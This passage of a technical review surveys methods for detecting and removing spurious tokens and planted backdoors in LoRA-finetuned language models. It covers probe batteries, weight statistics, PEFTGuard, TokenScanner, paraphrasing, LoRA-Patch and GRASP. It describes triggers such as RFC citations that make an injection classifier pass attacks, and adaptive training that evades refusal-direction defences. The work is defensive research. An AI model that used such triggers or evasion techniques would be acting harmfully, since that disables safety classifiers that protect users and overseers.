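Mateos Salles also proposes a quick check based on the model's attention. An attention head gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the model relies on an inserted date, much of the weight should go to that date, which lowers the entropy of the weights. Under the proposed rule, a dataset may contain a shortcut if the attention entropy for one class is consistently below 95% of the entropy for the other.

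The published examples come from arctic-embed-xs, finetuned on IMDB with dates in half of one class's reviews:

| Rank and dose | Review with dates | Review without dates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, one date | 6.627 | 7.584 | 87.4% |
| Rank 1, 10% of length | 6.895 | 7.595 | 90.8% |
| Rank 64, one date | 7.045 | 7.619 | 92.5% |
| Rank 64, 10% of length | 7.211 | 7.653 | 94.2% |

All four ratios are below 95%, but every comparison uses the same two reviews and a single attention head. The review with a single date is also shorter, with about 190 words and punctuation marks compared with about 310 in the one without. If a head spread its attention evenly over n tokens, the entropy would be log₂ n, or 7.6 bits for the shorter review and 8.3 for the longer one. The ratio would then be 91%, so the rule would flag this pair even if the date had no effect on the model's attention.

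Dividing each entropy by its maximum, log₂ n, roughly corrects for length. For one date at rank 1, the marked review's entropy is 88% of its maximum and the unmarked review's is 92%, which still suggests that attention is concentrated on the date. At rank 64, the figures are 93% and 92%, so the marked review's entropy is no longer lower.

More dates also weakened the signal at both ranks, probably because the model divided its attention among them. A heavily contaminated dataset could therefore be harder to flag than a lightly contaminated one.

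The thesis does not report this rule's false-positive rate, the share of clean datasets it would wrongly flag. Measuring that rate would require many reviews from each class and models finetuned on clean data. Comparing the same review with and without a date would test more fairly whether the date attracts attention.

### Trying out possible triggers

A user who has an adapter but not its training data can still run it on chosen inputs. Lelle did this with 21 prefixes, which together form a "probe battery". They were the trained trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical documents, five rare phrases and five claims of authority. For each prefix p, Lelle put it in front of the attack prompts in the test set and measured r_p, the share of prompts that the classifier let through. Two statistics summarize the results:

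outlier gap = (highest r_p) − (average r_p)

mean attack rate = average r_p

The gap is large when one prefix works much better than the rest, which happens if the adapter responds only to a particular phrase. The mean rises when many prefixes work. For an adapter with 20 poisoned examples, the gap was 0.44 and the mean 0.09. With 50 poisoned examples, the gap was 0.68 and the mean 0.32, and the adapter responded to almost any RFC citation. Both were below 0.02 for a clean adapter.

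To choose thresholds, Lelle calculated both statistics for four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, each with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Recall here is the share of poisoned adapters flagged by the lowest threshold that flags none of the clean ones:

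| Prefixes in the battery | Gap: AUC | Gap: recall | Mean: AUC | Mean: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 | 100% |
| Without the trained trigger | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 | 100% |
| Without any RFC citation | 0.908 | 83% | 0.925 | 87% |

A defender therefore doesn't need to guess the exact trigger if the battery contains something close to it. When the battery had no RFC citations, the detector missed only adapters with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, in which the backdoor was unreliable. It still caught the stronger backdoors because those adapters also responded, though weakly, to other technical citations.

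Lelle set the thresholds to the highest values among the four clean adapters, so the absence of false positives is not a finding. The thresholds are also very low. For the battery without the trained trigger, the limit is a gap of 0.025, which is about what results if the worst prefix lets through two of the 60 attack prompts. A clean classifier that made one or two more mistakes with one prefix would exceed it.

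The second trigger, a claim of authorization made up mostly of common words, exposed a weakness in the method. Lelle tested three adapters poisoned with this trigger and one clean adapter, using a battery that contained no similar phrase. The poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while the clean one had 0.029, so the gap could not distinguish them. The mean attack rate separated them better, at 0.014, 0.008 and 0.019 for the poisoned adapters and 0.004 for the clean one. Two of the three poisoned adapters were above the threshold of 0.008, and one was right at it.

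The same experiment produced a false alarm that Lelle doesn't discuss. With the full battery, now 45 prefixes, the clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025 from the first experiment. With more prefixes, a clean adapter is more likely to respond oddly to at least one, so the threshold should depend on the number of prefixes.

Lelle nevertheless concludes that the thresholds work without adjustment on other base models. The thresholds correctly classified every adapter tested on Qwen 7B and Llama 1B, but each model's test included only one clean adapter. On Llama, removing the RFC citations made no difference, because nine of the 25 remaining prefixes began with "per", the token those adapters responded to.

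An automatic search could reduce the dependence on a fixed list. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, searches for a small change to the input that pushes predictions towards one label. Lelle adapted the idea to text by trying 64 random prefixes of six tokens each and then improving them one token at a time. The scores perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, though random scores would do this one time in 20. Lelle describes the poisoned adapters as fully backdoored, but each was trained on 15 poisoned examples, and adapters trained on that many let through only 31% of triggered attacks in the main experiment.

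STRIP, another 2019 method, gave the opposite of its expected result on the same six adapters. It adds random ordinary text to an input and measures how uncertain the predictions become, on the assumption that a trigger will keep the answer fixed. The clean classifiers kept predicting INJECTION, while the poisoned ones became less certain because the trigger and the added text favored different answers. The standard rule treats low uncertainty as suspicious, so it would have ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one.

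### Measuring the adapter's weights

The weights can reveal a backdoor without anyone running the model. For each adapted matrix, Lelle computed the root mean square of the entries in the update BA, which measures the typical size of an entry and makes matrices of different dimensions comparable. The 1.5B adapters cover seven matrices in each of 28 layers, so each adapter has 196 such values. Of the 19 statistics that Lelle derived from the weights, the best was the standard deviation of these values, which takes less than a second to compute.

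The next table gives the range of this standard deviation for clean and poisoned adapters, in units of 10⁻⁵:

| Base model and rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 7.75 to 8.13 | 8.29 to 8.55 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 10.24 to 10.52 | 10.62 to 11.19 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 12.55 to 12.81 | 13.04 to 13.43 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 5.78 to 6.32 | 5.73 to 6.42 | 0.65 |

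At rank 16 on the 1.5B model, the statistic separated four clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones. It also detected all six poisoned adapters that one or both behavioural statistics had missed when the battery contained no RFC citations. The separation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the two groups is only 0.10. That is about a third of the range among the clean adapters, although Lelle describes it as roughly ten times that range. A fifth clean adapter could easily score between the two groups or among the poisoned ones, especially if its developer had used a different learning rate or trained it for longer.

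The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The rank-16 threshold of 10.52 misses every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flags every clean one at rank 32. This is easy to fix because an adapter's configuration file normally includes its rank.

The failure on the 7B model is more serious. Changing the random seed shifted the statistic by up to 0.64 between adapters with the same number of poisoned examples, while changing the number of poisoned examples shifted it by at most 0.27 for a given seed. A defender doesn't know what value a clean adapter with the same seed would have had, so they can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of the seed. None of the 19 statistics had an AUC above 0.70, and the best one detected nine of the 19 poisoned adapters.

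On Llama 1B, the standard deviation was again nearly useless (AUC 0.56), but the average size of the updates separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With groups this small, a meaningless statistic would separate them by chance one time in ten, counting separation in either direction. Choosing the best of 19 statistics after seeing the results makes a chance separation more likely.

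Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for a different pattern. They expected that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response would concentrate the update in a few directions. For each of four attention matrices, they calculated five statistics: the largest singular value, the overall size of the update, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values, and how often unusually large entries occur. A simple classifier combined these 20 numbers into a score.

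They trained one such detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters. Each detector correctly classified all 50 benign and 50 poisoned test adapters. But the test adapters used the same two triggers as the training ones, and the experiments applied LoRA only to the one layer that the detector examined. An ordinary adapter covers many layers, so a backdoor could be in a different layer or spread across several. Lelle, whose adapters covered every layer, found that measures of concentration did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64.

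Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade their detector. They acknowledge that an attacker could train an adapter to spread its update over more directions, though this might make the backdoor less reliable.

### Training a detector on many adapters

A detector can learn to recognize backdoored adapters from a larger collection of examples. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduces PADBench, a collection of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters. It covers several base models, five PEFT methods, four ways of planting a trigger, and tasks including sentiment classification, question answering and instruction following.

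The PEFTGuard detector takes the full update BA for the query and value matrices of each attention layer and stacks them into one large array. A convolutional network, often used for images, then classifies the array as benign or backdoored. BA has the same dimensions whatever the rank, so one detector can examine adapters of different ranks. The drawback is the size of the input, which for Llama-2-7B is more than a billion numbers (two 4096 by 4096 matrices in each of 32 layers).

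PEFTGuard reached 99% accuracy on classification adapters and 100% on text-generation adapters. Sun and colleagues also report that it can recognize attack types absent from its training data and that it withstood five methods of disguising an adapter, including adding random noise.

Later tests found that it transfers less well to new attacks. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, trained PEFTGuard on one type of attack from PADBench and tested it on the other three. They also tested their own detector, Z-PEFT, which summarizes the singular values of each attention head's update in 16 numbers. The adapters in this experiment classify news articles by topic. Each cell gives the AUC of PEFTGuard, followed by that of Z-PEFT:

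| Attack used for training | Tested on inserted sentence | Tested on rare words | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.996 / 0.999 | 0.670 / 0.829 | 0.845 / 0.917 | 0.718 / 0.882 |
| Rare words | 0.851 / 0.903 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.828 / 0.776 | 0.795 / 0.894 |
| Sentence structure | 0.892 / 0.880 | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.849 / 0.959 |
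| Writing style | 0.965 / 0.952 | 0.662 / 0.872 | 0.986 / 0.996 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Both detectors were almost perfect on the attack they had trained on. Across the 12 combinations that tested a detector on a new attack, the average AUC was 0.82 for PEFTGuard and 0.87 for Z-PEFT. At an AUC of 0.87, a threshold that flags 1% of clean adapters would catch only about 23% of poisoned ones, assuming the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread.

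Pitzalis and colleagues ran the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on the same adapters, and it did badly even on attacks from its own training data. Its AUC was 0.45 for rare words, 0.41 for sentence structure and 0.64 for writing style. The version they describe uses five numbers per adapter instead of 20, and PADBench provides only two of the four attention matrices needed to compute all 20. The test therefore shows that the perfect scores depended on the original conditions, but not how well the full method would have done.

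According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a later attack called CBA can make PEFTGuard ineffective by combining weights so that the backdoor is hard to separate from the rest of the adapter.

All these detectors learned from deliberately planted backdoors. An accidental shortcut may leave a weaker signal in the weights, because the training labels are correct and the model never has to learn to let the token override the text. To test this, one could train adapters on data with dates inserted at the SSTI settings, then run the detectors on those adapters.

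### Scanning the whole vocabulary

A probe battery covers only the words that a defender thinks to include. *TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) avoids this limit by testing every token in the vocabulary. The method is for adapters to text-to-image models, where a backdoored adapter produces an image the attacker chose when the trigger appears in the prompt.

The method relies on how training changes the weights. Each training step on a prompt with the trigger adds a matrix of the form −ηδhᵀ to the update ΔW, where η is the learning rate, δ is the gradient at the layer's output, and h is the vector for the trigger token. If these additions point in similar directions, they accumulate, and ΔW produces an unusually large output whenever the input is close to h.

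TokenScanner inserts each token into four short templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and computes its vector h. For adapters that change the image-generating network, the token's score is the median of

‖ΔW_K h‖ × ‖ΔW_V h‖

over the templates and layers, where ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the updates to a layer's key and value matrices. The adapter's score is the sum of its five highest token scores divided by the sum of its 20 highest. If all 20 are equal, the result is 0.25, and it approaches 1 when a few tokens dominate. For adapters that change the text encoder, the method instead measures how far the adapter moves each token's vector. A scan takes between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds because the model doesn't have to generate any images.

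Liu and Zhang set the threshold at the 90th percentile of 200 benign reference adapters, without using any backdoored ones. They then tested 840 backdoored adapters and 840 popular public ones that they treated as benign. The AUC was 0.96, and the method flagged 96.6% of the backdoored adapters and 11.0% of the benign ones. Raising the threshold to the 95th percentile reduced these rates to 84.3% and 5.2%.

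The scan also identifies the likely trigger. The highest-scoring token belonged to the trigger in 89.4% of the backdoored adapters, and at least one of the top five did in 99.4%. A defender can then put those tokens in a prompt and look at the images it produces.

Some of the false alarms may come from harmless activation words. Many image adapters have a word that calls up the character or style they were trained on, and Liu and Zhang found that such words also produce strong responses. The method can also miss a trigger whose effect spreads to similar tokens. In a test on other image models, the trigger "pass=9071" raised the scores of more than 900 tokens, so the top five no longer stood out from the top 20. Comparing the top 1,000 with the top 4,000 restored full detection, but a defender wouldn't know in advance to use this setting.

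Liu and Zhang tested only image models. A similar scan of language-model adapters would address the main weakness of Lelle's probe battery. But because it would score tokens one at a time, it could miss a trigger that works only as a combination of common words.

### False alarms when poisoned adapters are rare

Experiments often use similar numbers of clean and poisoned adapters, or more poisoned ones, but a public site probably hosts far more clean ones. Suppose a site has 100,000 adapters and one in a thousand is poisoned. A detector with perfect recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags all 100 poisoned adapters and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 100 of the 1,099 flagged adapters, or about 9%, are poisoned.

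With TokenScanner's measured rates, the site would flag about 10,900 clean adapters and 97 poisoned ones, so about one in 114 flagged adapters would be poisoned. The stricter threshold would improve this to about one in 63 but would miss 16 of the 100 poisoned adapters.

For half of the flagged adapters to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence requires testing about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms. Lelle's main experiment included only four clean adapters, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each of their detectors on 50. Even with no false alarms among 50, the true rate could be almost 6%.

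A second test can make a high false-positive rate manageable. If the site runs another detector on the 1,099 flagged adapters, also with perfect recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about ten clean adapters remain flagged alongside the 100 poisoned ones. Errors from two statistics computed from the same weights are unlikely to be independent, so a better second step is to run each flagged adapter with its suspected trigger. A false alarm matters less to a single user choosing between several similar adapters, who can download another one.

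## Removing spurious tokens and their effect

A developer who finds a spurious token with a scan can delete it from every training example before finetuning. If the token is unknown, the developer needs a method that cleans all of the text, repairs the model after finetuning, or changes how the model learns.

### Paraphrasing the training data

An inserted date or HTML tag seldom fits the sentence around it, so a language model asked to reword the sentence may leave it out. To test this, Mateos Salles inserted one token at a random position in every Rotten Tomatoes training example of one class. Llama 3 8B or Qwen2 7B then paraphrased the training data, and DistilBERT learned from the result. The retention rate is the share of inserted tokens still present after paraphrasing:

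| Inserted token | Retention, Llama 3 | Manipulation success, Llama 3 | Retention, Qwen2 | Manipulation success, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML tag | 6.7% | 21.5% | 3.1% | 18.9% |
| Exclamation marks | 9.9% | 19.4% | 4.9% | 18.8% |
| Date | 12.0% | 20.4% | 11.0% | 18.9% |
| Colour | 15.9% | 21.1% | 5.7% | 17.9% |
| Country | 18.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 18.1% |

Paraphrasing removed most of the tags and exclamation marks. Mateos Salles reports that manipulation success fell from 50.1% to 18.8% as a result, and concludes that enough tokens remained to manipulate the model.

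However, the 18.8% is probably ordinary error, since DistilBERT gets about as many of these reviews wrong without any inserted token. The thesis's definition of manipulation success, if taken literally, excludes such errors, which favours Mateos Salles's interpretation.

But the score doesn't rise with retention, as it should if surviving tokens caused the wrong predictions. With Qwen2, country names survived almost seven times as often as HTML tags, yet their score was slightly lower. The 50.1% also doesn't fit the literal definition well, because half of the test reviews already belong to the class that the token signals. The score could exceed 50% only if the token made the model misclassify some reviews in that class. Measuring the same models' errors on the same reviews without the token would show whether the token caused the wrong predictions. The present evidence suggests that paraphrasing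 removed most or all of the token's control in this experiment.

Low retention doesn't guarantee safety. One class has about 4,250 training reviews, so a retention rate of 20% leaves about 850 marked ones. Eshuijs and colleagues needed only 72 reviews to make GPT-2 follow an actor's name, but their shortcut used the same two names throughout. If each Rotten Tomatoes review received a random country, any one country would remain in only a few reviews, which may be why the effect was so weak.

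A developer can paraphrase a dataset without knowing what the spurious token is. The effect on accuracy depends on the model. Mateos Salles trained three models on paraphrased reviews with no inserted tokens and tested them on original reviews. DistilBERT's accuracy was 76.1%, down from 79.7% when it was trained on the original text, while arctic-embed-l's stayed at about 86%. The accuracy of DialoGPT-medium, an older conversational model, fell from 78.7% to 59.4%. It returned to 78.6% when the test reviews were also paraphrased, but a developer relying on this would have to paraphrase every input the model receives.

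### Names that survive

Names are harder to remove because a paraphraser can give them a role in the sentence. In one negative review, the inserted colour "Aquamarine" became the title of a disappointing film, and in a positive review, "Argentina" became the subject of a film biography. Mateos Salles and colleagues warn that such rewrites can reinforce the false correlation. The token also becomes harder to notice because the new sentence reads naturally.

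On Rotten Tomatoes, "Shakespeare" survived paraphrasing in 75% of cases with Llama 3 8B, 61% with Qwen2 7B and 82% with Mistral 7B. A larger paraphraser helped only a little on this dataset: Llama 3 70B kept "Tokyo" about 75% of the time, versus 79% for the 8B model. Gemma 7B kept most names less than 15% of the time, but mainly because it returned incomplete paraphrases, so a low retention rate can mean that the paraphraser also dropped part of the review.

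Semantic type doesn't fully explain these results. Qwen2 7B kept 21% of country names in the first experiment but kept "Houston" 51% of the time in a later one, although both are place names. Part of the difference may come from how retention was calculated. If the 21% is a share of the whole training set, only half of which had a token, the actual retention rate for countries would be about 42%.

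Paraphrasing can fail badly, as shown by the experiment with opposite-class tokens, where 62.4% to 85.2% of predictions changed. But Mateos Salles selected the experiment's eight cases because more than 75% of the tokens had survived paraphrasing. No experiment covers retention rates between about 21% and 75%, so it isn't clear how many tokens must survive to steer the model.

Grammar correction takes less compute than paraphrasing but removed even fewer tokens. Mateos Salles tested GECToR, which marks individual words for editing, and a corrector built on the language model T5, both separately and together. They left in place between 69.5% and 95.1% of the inserted tokens, which were six names, "10%" and "$5". Grammar correctors are designed to preserve the writer's words, and a correctly spelled name contains little to correct. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, the workshop paper that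 reports these experiments, calls paraphrasing a partial defence against easy injections, which fits the results for tags and punctuation.

### Dropping part of the weight change

A developer who has already finetuned a model can try to remove the shortcut from its weights. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, start with the change that full finetuning made to each weight matrix, ΔW = W_finetuned − W_base. Singular value decomposition writes this change as a sum,

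ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

ordered from the largest singular value σ to the smallest. Each term responds to one direction v in the input and adds to one direction u in the output. Sun and Troitskii keep the first k terms, discard the rest and add the result back to the base weights. For a matrix with 896 singular values, keeping 10% leaves 90 terms.

Sun and Troitskii tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on four classification datasets. One was CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of identity groups, such as religions, often occur with the label "toxic". They measured the group gap, which is the accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer minus the accuracy on examples where it gives the wrong one. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, truncation reduced this gap by at least 23% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. They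 report that the gap shrank most on CivilComments, by a factor of five, but the largest reduction in their detailed results is 68%, or a factor of about three.

Keeping the smallest terms instead destroyed accuracy faster than it reduced the gap, and keeping a random selection fell in between. The result therefore depends on which terms are kept, as well as how many. Sun and Troitskii propose that finetuning puts broad task patterns in the larger terms and weaker, less consistent shortcuts in the smaller ones (the "tail").

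The method failed on the dataset most like SSTI. Sun and Troitskii put a fixed marker at the start of every negative IMDB training review and tested on reviews where half of each class had the marker. The finetuned model got 51% right, with an 83-point accuracy gap between groups. If the groups were equal in size, accuracy was about 92% on reviews where the marker's presence or absence matched the training pattern and about 10% on the rest. Truncation raised accuracy to 87% and closed nearly all of the gap, but only by undoing the finetuning. The base model already scored 88% on this task. On a task the base model can't do, the same truncation would leave a model that ignores the marker but still can't do the task.

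The results also don't carry over to LoRA. On CivilComments, adapters trained at ranks 16 to 256 never combined high accuracy with a small gap between groups. Sun and Troitskii suggest that a fixed rank forces the task and the shortcut into the same few directions, leaving no separate tail to remove.

The method needs the base weights but no further training. Sun and Troitskii say it needs no group labels, but they chose how many terms to keep by measuring accuracy and the group gap on a test set balanced between groups. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't build such a test set and would have to guess how many terms to keep.

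### LoRA-Patch

LoRA-Patch is a defence for people who trust their base model but not a downloaded adapter. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, tested it on backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Their method depends on the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. At layer l,

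r_l = average of h_l on harmful prompts − average of h_l on harmless prompts,

where h_l is the vector at that layer. Huo and colleagues compute r_l with and without the adapter and measure the cosine of the angle between the results. On Llama 3.1 8B, one clean adapter turned the refusal direction moderately, while five backdoored ones turned it much further. All five had trained on examples of compliance with harmful requests, which could by itself have changed the refusal direction. A backdoor that makes a classifier answer BENIGN might leave it alone.

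LoRA-Patch corrects the model while it runs. In the last eight layers, it replaces each vector h with

h + 1.1b + 0.6o.

Here b is the base model's refusal direction and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to b, both scaled to length one. The next table gives averages over five attacks, before and after the patch, for adapters trained on mathematics problems and on commonsense questions:

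| Model | Attack success, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Attack success, commonsense | Accuracy, commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% → 39.0% | 72.3% → 70.3% | 73.5% → 42.0% | 82.4% → 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% → 40.2% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 75.4% → 60.4% | 79.7% → 80.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% → 50.1% | 59.7% → 57.4% | 78.6% → 71.1% | 80.2% → 79.9% |

The patch lowered average accuracy by at most 2.3 points, but it left at least 39% of attacks working, and it hardly helped on Mistral with the commonsense adapters. Further finetuning on clean data did worse, leaving average attack success on Llama 3 8B at 78.4%. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* also presents evidence that clean training with LoRA seldom overrides a trigger.

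Stronger steering lowers attack success further but also reduces accuracy more. Against one attack on Llama 3 8B, the strongest setting reduced success from 71.7% to 10.1%, while accuracy fell from 71.3% to 66.3%. The choice of layers matters even more, since steering the middle layers stopped every attack but reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems to zero.

The defender needs access to the model's internal vectors and a set of harmful and harmless prompts, but doesn't need to know the trigger. The harmless prompts don't have to come from the adapter's task. On Llama 3 8B, generic instructions worked better than mathematics problems. Average attack success was 22.8% rather than 39.0%, and accuracy was slightly higher.

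An attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it. Huo and colleagues trained backdoored adapters with an extra penalty for changing the refusal direction. The patch reduced average attack success from 79.0% to 35.4% on adapters trained without the penalty, but only from 79.2% to 62.2% on adapters trained with it.

The correction pushes every input towards refusal, whether or not it contains a trigger, so it can block harmful answers without affecting the link between the trigger and the behaviour. This is useful in a chat model, but it doesn't help a film-review classifier whose output is determined by dates in the input, because the classifier has no refusal behaviour to restore.

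### Backdoors that return after a repair

Some repairs suppress a trigger almost completely, yet leave a model that quickly relearns it. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied adapters that produce malicious output, such as commands that give an attacker control of a computer. For each adapted matrix, they compared the adapter's output with and without an added phrase and found the direction u in which the outputs differed most. They then removed this direction from B:

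B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B.

This reduced attack success from 60.4% to zero in less than five seconds. Adding a polite ending such as ", thank you" instead of the trigger gave nearly the same direction, because B stretches most inputs towards its largest singular direction. The defender therefore needs only the adapter, its base model and a dozen ordinary instructions. Fu and Gao expect the method to fail when an adapter spreads the backdoor evenly over several directions, and it did fail on one of the models they tested.

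They then finetuned the repaired models on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the trigger worked in 92% to 100% of cases for most of the repairs they compared, including removal of a single direction, truncation of singular values and LoRA-Patch. A clean base model showed no backdoor after one pass but was fully backdoored after two. Repair had left a trace that made the trigger easier to relearn, although a clean model needed only one more pass to learn it.

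The trace remains because the repair changes B but not A. A still maps the trigger to a distinctive set of numbers, which gradient updates can use to rebuild the missing direction in B. Fu and Gao's own alternative removes six directions from both A and B in a rank-8 adapter and replaces them with directions from a benign adapter. The trigger stayed inactive after one pass but worked 43% of the time after two.

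Suppression may be enough for someone who only runs the repaired adapter. The risk is greater for a user who continues training it on data that an attacker can influence. Truncation also seems a poor defence for adapters, because in these results the trigger's effect lay close to the largest singular direction, which truncation keeps.

### Balanced and counterfactual data

A developer who knows the spurious token can also add it to examples of the other class until it no longer predicts the label. In the earlier example with 25,000 reviews, half of the positive ones have a date. Adding dates to half of the negative reviews gives four groups of 6,250, and the entropy of the label given a date rises from zero to 1 bit. In a classifier with one weight per word, training steps on dated negative reviews now lower the date's weight, while steps on dated positive ones raise it. The reviewers' words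 stay the same, so this should reduce accuracy only slightly.

Phrases that belong to the text need more careful editing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) ranks word pairs in natural language inference data by how strongly they are associated with a label. It then samples examples containing the highest-ranked pairs and uses a language model to rewrite each example so that its correct label changes. Each pair then occurs with conflicting labels, and its probability of predicting any one label moves towards 50%. The method finds the pairs automatically, but it relies on the language model to write examples that actually have the new label.

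Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, address correlations that a model learned in pretraining. They split a prediction into two steps, event estimation and event intervention, to keep those correlations from determining the answer. Models with about 3 billion parameters, finetuned this way on 100 examples, did better than ordinarily finetuned models on tests of causal and logical reasoning, including questions unlike those in training. With inserted tokens, the misleading correlation comes from the finetuning data instead.

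### Reweighting and last-layer retraining

Reweighting gives some training examples more influence on the loss. Last-layer retraining is a variant that needs less compute. It freezes everything below the final classification layer and trains a replacement for that layer on data held out from the original training. It assumes that the model has learned the relevant features but that its last layer gives too much weight to the shortcut.

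*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) investigated why retraining a model's last layer on held-out data sometimes helps even when that data looks as unbalanced as the training data. The researchers measured accuracy on the model's worst-performing group, where a group is a combination of a label and a spurious feature. Retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training data. It helped a lot when the balance was better, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the data rather than from retraining the last layer. The experiments used BERT and an image classifier, not LoRA adapters.

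One method they examined, automatic feature reweighting, needs no group labels for training. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

β exp(−γp),

where p is the probability the model gives the correct label, β corrects for unequal class sizes and γ controls how strongly the weight depends on p. With γ = 4, a dated positive review that the model classifies with p = 0.99 gets about one sixteenth the weight of an undated one with p = 0.3.

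Such weights would make undated reviews count more in training, but they can't fix the shortcut if dates never occur in negative reviews. In the simple classifier, every step on a dated review would still raise the date's weight, and reweighting would change only the size of the step. Balancing the groups also fails because the group of dated negative reviews is empty. The developer first has to find or create dated negative reviews, which requires knowing what the shortcut is.

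### Blocking a direction during LoRA training

GRASP, the method proposed in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, tries to find the shortcut without labels. It first finetunes an ordinary adapter and finds the largest singular direction of each update, given by the vectors u and v. It then discards the adapter and trains a new one, removing that direction from every gradient g:

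g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

The angle brackets measure how much of g lies along uvᵀ. The base model keeps what it already learned in this direction, but finetuning can't easily add to it.

The researchers tested GRASP on a 32-billion-weight model trained to write insecure code, and on 1.5-billion-weight models trained on bad medical advice and right-leaning financial posts. Training of this kind can affect answers on unrelated subjects:

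| Training data | Unwanted effect, ordinary LoRA | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary LoRA | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned answers | 0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned answers | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 13.7-point shift to the right | 6.1-point shift | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

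The figures for misaligned answers exclude incoherent ones. The task score in the first two rows measures how well the model learned the flawed behaviour it was trained on. GRASP reduced performance on these tasks little or not at all, but it required a second training run.

GRASP's success depends on the shortcut producing a stronger and more consistent gradient than the task. The supporting theorem also assumes that the task is complex enough to spread over many directions, which may not be true of sentiment classification with two labels. If one direction carries both the reviewer's opinion and the date, blocking it would remove useful learning along with the shortcut. Testing GRASP on IMDB with inserted dates would show whether this happens.

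### The information-bottleneck proposal

Mateos Salles suggests a LoRA variant based on the information bottleneck, a method for learning a compressed representation Z of the input X that still predicts the label Y. It minimizes

I(X; Z) − βI(Z; Y),

where I is the mutual information between two variables and β sets the value of predicting the label. The thesis leaves the variant untested. Mateos Salles hopes that compression would discard spurious features and keep what is causally relevant to the label.

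The objective doesn't measure causal relevance, though, and it can favour the shortcut. Suppose every positive training review has a date, and a feature based on the reviewer's opinion agrees with the label 90% of the time. Each feature takes 1 bit to store, but the date provides 1 bit of information about the label and the opinion only 0.53, so the bottleneck favours the date. If only half of the positive reviews have a date, a feature that is positive whenever a review has a date or a favourable opinion provides 0.62 bits and takes almost the same storage, so compression still favours using the date.

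Related methods face the same difficulty to different degrees. *Not All Directions Matter* (2026) gives each of an adapter's r directions a gate between 0 and 1 and trains the gates to keep information about the label while discarding other information about the input. The gates would therefore also keep information about an inserted token that predicts the label. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) connects the bottleneck to a penalty for moving the model's output away from that of a reference model. If the reference model ignores dates, the penalty would make them somewhat harder to learn, but it also discourages changes that the task requires.

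*Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025) tests FVAE-LoRA, a different way of separating useful information from the rest. During training, it encodes each layer's input in two parts. Only one contributes to the adapter's output, while the other absorbs details needed to reconstruct the input. The researchers compared it with ordinary LoRA on three image datasets with misleading features, such as backgrounds that usually go with one kind of bird. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 54.8% to 62.0% on one dataset, from 75.5% to 75.9% on another and from 40.0% to 43.3% on the third. Average accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points, and the defender didn't need to identify the misleading feature. But results varied between runs by up to 8 points, and every dataset included some training images that didn't fit the misleading pattern. In SSTI data, by contrast, the inserted token never appears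 with the wrong label.
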